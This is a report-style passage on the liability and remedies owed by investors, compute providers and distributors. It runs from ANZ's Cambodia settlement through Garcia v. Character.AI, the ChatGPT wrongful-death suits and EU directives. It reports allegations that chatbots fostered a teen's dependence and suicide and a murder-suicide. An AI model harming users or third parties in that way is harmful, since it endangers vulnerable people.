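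In October 2014 Inclusive Development International and its partner Equitable Cambodia complained to the Australian National Contact Point on behalf of 681 families. Mediation began in late 2015 and failed, and the office did not finish its statement until June 2018. These dates come from the OECD case database entry *ANZ Banking Group, and Inclusive Development International and Equitable Cambodia*. The office found ANZ's decision to take on this client "difficult to reconcile" with the bank's own policies. It recommended better screening and a complaints procedure, but did not recommend anything for the families.

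The campaigners then questioned ANZ's chief executive, Shayne Elliott, at the annual meeting and lobbied members of parliament. In October 2018 Elliott told a parliamentary committee that the bank was considering compensation. He pointed out that the loan had paid for a refinery, not the land, but added that this was no excuse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ANZ boss says bank will consider compensating Cambodians forced off farms*. He also said the profit on such a loan would have been very small.

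The two sides met again on 7 February 2020 and reached an agreement, which the Australian NCP's *Follow Up Statement* (2020) summarises. ANZ acknowledged that its due diligence had been inadequate and agreed to give the communities its gross profit from the loan, but said it was not legally liable. The exact terms are confidential, and the public statement doesn't cover whether ANZ contributed to the evictions or was only linked to them. The non-profits distributed money to 1,096 families and set some aside for local projects.

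The agreement came five years and four months after the complaint and about nine years after the loan. Inclusive Development International says it is only the third known case in the 20-year history of the National Contact Points in which a complaint led to money for the complainants. The case suggests that a determined campaign can get money from a bank, but the official procedure alone had produced none by 2018.

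### Why profit is a poor measure

Nobody has published what ANZ paid. If it made a gross profit of 2% a year on the whole $40 million for three years, that would total $2.4 million. The whole sum would come to about $2,200 for each of the 1,096 families, which is surely less than the value of a farm that feeds a family.

Profit is a practical basis for a remedy because the bank can calculate it from its own books, and keeping money earned from an eviction is hard to defend. The Australian office described handing over revenue as one way to meet the Guidelines, not the limit of what a company may owe.

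A remedy for the women has to be based on what they lost, because one based on what an AI lab's backer earned would be almost useless. The blackmailer's pictures took 1.4 hours of chip time, which at $3 an hour earned the compute provider about $4 before costs.

### Google and the Character.AI lawsuits

The most important American case about a backer's liability has been Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became dependent on the app's chatbots and killed himself.

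Google was both a compute provider to Character.AI and an investor in it. According to Garcia's complaint, the company's founders developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google, and in 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left to start Character.AI. From May 2023 Google supplied the company with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired the founders.

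In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services was not aiding it. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida let the case against Google proceed on two theories.

The first theory is that Google supplied a component of a defective product. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker "substantially participates" in building it into the product and this makes the product defective and causes the harm. The judge said that Character.AI's use of technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

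The second theory was **aiding and abetting**, which requires a wrong by someone else, actual knowledge of it, and substantial help. Carelessness about a customer's conduct does not count as knowledge. Garcia relied on Google's research, in which employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. The judge held that this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. She also noted, on the question of substantial help, that Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers and catered to Character.AI's needs.

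At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling settled only that Garcia could try to prove them. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Google or Character.AI might have fixed the problems after 2021, and evidence of this could have changed the outcome before trial. The objection is fair because a warning about one model in a laboratory doesn't show what Google knew about another company's app two years later.

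Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology industry groups, supported Google's request for an early appeal and argued that Supreme Court precedent protects cloud providers.

Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial, a court filing showed on 7 January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other plaintiffs can still cite the ruling, but it doesn't bind other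 courts, and no jury has considered what Google knew.

Nine months later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A family that sued it now would have to wait with its other creditors, so a solvent backer is a far more valuable defendant.

### When does a service become help?

American courts have usually protected companies that give a wrongdoer the same service they give everyone else. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul. The group had used the platforms as anyone could, and the companies had done little more than fail to remove it. In June 2025 the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided dealers who sold to traffickers.

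Banks have often won for similar reasons. The Florida judge in the Garcia case cited a ruling that a bank's disregard of "red flags" on an account does not prove knowledge. She also cited a 2024 ruling in favour of JPMorgan Chase, where the plaintiff had shown only that the bank should have known of a fraud. But an appeals court let a claim against Wells Fargo over a Ponzi scheme go ahead, because the bank's own investigator had examined the fraudster's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity.

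A financier can also lose at trial. In October 2025 a New York jury ordered the French bank BNP Paribas to pay three Sudanese refugees more than $20 million, after finding that its services had helped Sudan's former government commit atrocities. The jury applied Swiss law, so the verdict doesn't change the American test. The bank said it would appeal.

The legal test differs most from the OECD's standards for the compute provider that renewed the lab's contract after six months of credible reports. Under the standards, it may have contributed to the blackmail by renewing. In an American court, the reports would help prove knowledge, but renting out ordinary machines would probably still count as a routine service. The reseller that had already closed an account belonging to the same owner would be at greater legal risk because it gave him the tool he used. Even so, the women would have to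 show that the reseller knew about the new abuse, not just that it should have guessed.

### Microsoft and the ChatGPT lawsuits

Microsoft faces a more direct accusation. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, its chief executive and Microsoft in San Francisco. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) describes it as the first case against an AI company over harm to a third party. It resembles the blackmail case more than Garcia's did because Adams, like the women, was not the model's user.

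The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Fortune (2025). If the estate can prove this, Microsoft can't defend itself as a distant supplier, because the claim concerns its own decision. The allegation resembles the examples of the steel plant's investor and the venture director who voted against paying for the filter. Influence can increase a backer's legal risk, since a company with no say over a release can't face a claim for approving it.

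The suit also lists twenty unidentified OpenAI employees and investors as defendants. California plaintiffs often do this so they can add people later, once documents show who did what. For now, investors can learn very little about their risk from this.

Owning shares is seldom enough to make an investor liable for a company's wrongs. Under Florida's test, which the judge set out in the Garcia case, a shareholder is liable only if it dominated the company so completely that the company had no independent existence, used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so. A fund that owns four percent of a lab falls far short of this test. The women would need evidence of something the fund itself did, and a vote by the director it nominated might not be enough, because she acts for the lab when she votes.

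The cases against Microsoft are still at an early stage and could last for years. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers the Adams suit, which it lists under the name of First County Bank. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits in July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

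The son's estate has sued separately in federal court over his suicide. In April, a judge refused to pause that case because he doubted that the state proceedings would settle everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). The state and federal courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

On 14 October 2026, eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, announced lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these lawsuits to the states' earlier claims against Meta. If states win large sums from labs, private victims may have more reason to look for a backer that can still pay.

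### What the European directives cover

The European Union came close to making the OECD's approach enforceable in court. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required member states to let victims claim damages from companies that intentionally or negligently failed to prevent certain harms. An amendment in February 2026 removed this EU-wide rule. National law now decides whether a victim can sue, although a victim who wins must still get full compensation. Regulators can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

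The amended directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. They have until July 2029 to comply. Microsoft, Amazon and Google almost certainly meet these thresholds, but most venture firms are far too small.

The main obstacle for the women is what the directive covers, not size. On the selling side, it covers partners that distribute, transport or store a company's products on its behalf, but not what customers do with the products. Financial firms don't have to examine the businesses they lend to or invest in, and investment funds are outside the directive. The women could argue that a cloud company running a model without proper safeguards does harm through its own operations, which the directive does cover. That argument is reasonable for a marketplace, but it would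 be much harder to make against a company that only rents out servers.

The other European law, the new Product Liability Directive, could help them more. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. People can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other things, but not for a breach of privacy by itself. A woman with a diagnosed illness caused by the blackmail might have a claim, while another who was humiliated but not ill would have to rely on other laws.

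She would sue the company that developed the model or sold it under its own name. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. If there is no such company to sue, a distributor becomes liable unless it says within a month who supplied it. A reseller that puts its own brand on the lab's model therefore takes on a manufacturer's liability, while one that sells it under the lab's name can usually avoid liability by naming the lab.

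The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product, or connected it to the product, and this made the product defective. A lab whose model runs inside another company's photo-editing service could face a claim on this basis. The compute provider is safer because, even if a court treated its cloud service as a component, the servers worked as they should. But under Florida's rule, a supplier whose component works perfectly can still be liable if it helped build the component into a dangerous product.

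Under the directive, the blackmailer's part in the harm would not reduce the lab's liability, and when several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. In the $300,000 example, a court that found the model defective could make the lab pay for everything the directive covers, instead of leaving the women to bear the blackmailer's unpaid half. But the women would first have to persuade the court that an image model is defective when it produces what a criminal requests, which European courts have yet to decide.

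The table applies all this to the three kinds of backer. It assumes that none of them also developed the model.

| Backer | UN and OECD standards | Liability in the United States | Liability in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority investor | Press the lab to provide a remedy; repair its own part if it contributed | Very unlikely through shares alone; possible if it knowingly helped in a wrong | Not liable under the product directive; funds are outside the due diligence directive |
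| Compute provider | The same, with a stronger case for contribution if it ignored credible reports | Unlikely for a standard service; possible if it knew of the danger and adapted its service | Unlikely, unless its own component was defective |
| Distribution partner | Repair its own part if it sold carelessly or weakened the safeguards | Possible as a seller of a defective product, if the court treats the model as a product | Liable as a manufacturer if it sells under its own name; as an importer, or sometimes as a distributor, otherwise |

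### Is it safer not to know?

On its own, the Garcia ruling could give cloud companies a reason to stop studying the dangers of their customers' models, because Google's internal research became evidence against it and American law requires actual knowledge for aiding liability. Stopping that research would defeat the purpose of due diligence.

A hypothetical example shows how liability can discourage a compute provider from investigating a lab's model. Suppose the provider faces a possible judgment of $50 million. If it asks no questions, there is a 10% chance of serious harm and, if harm occurs, a 10% chance that a court holds it liable, so its expected cost is $500,000. If it investigates, the lab fixes some problems and the chance of harm falls to 4%. But the provider now has a file of warnings, so the chance of liability if harm occurs increases to 40%. Its expected cost rises to $800,000,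 even though investigating cut the chance of harm by more than half.

But if the court gives the company credit for acting on what it found, and that brings the chance of liability back down to 10%, the company's expected cost is $200,000 and investigating is the cheapest course. The commentary to the UN's Guiding Principles says that proper due diligence should help a company answer legal claims, but companies shouldn't assume that due diligence will excuse everything. American courts consider how a defendant behaved, but no rule guarantees a cloud company this kind of credit.

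Ignorance also gives a backer limited legal protection. American courts often treat a company as knowing something if it strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can rely on what a company should have known, and a seller of a defective product may be liable whatever it knew. A backer that sells the model therefore gains little by not investigating. Under the European product directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, so withholding a report could hurt a company more than having written it.

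The temptation not to investigate is strongest for investors and pure compute providers, whose main legal risk is a claim that they knowingly helped. They may also keep their distance from a lab's decisions, since adapting a service or approving a release creates evidence of involvement. But the OECD asks them to get involved when a lab's precautions are poor. A backer can reduce this conflict by putting its demands in writing and recording what it did when the lab refused. In the Wells Fargo case, the bank got into trouble because its investigator allegedly found something and the scheme went on, not because it had an investigator.

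Companies also avoid apologising or paying because they fear that a court will treat it as an admission of liability. ANZ dealt with this by admitting poor checks, paying the families and denying legal liability in the same public statement. The marketplace could offer to pay for the women's therapy on similar terms, without requiring them to promise not to sue.
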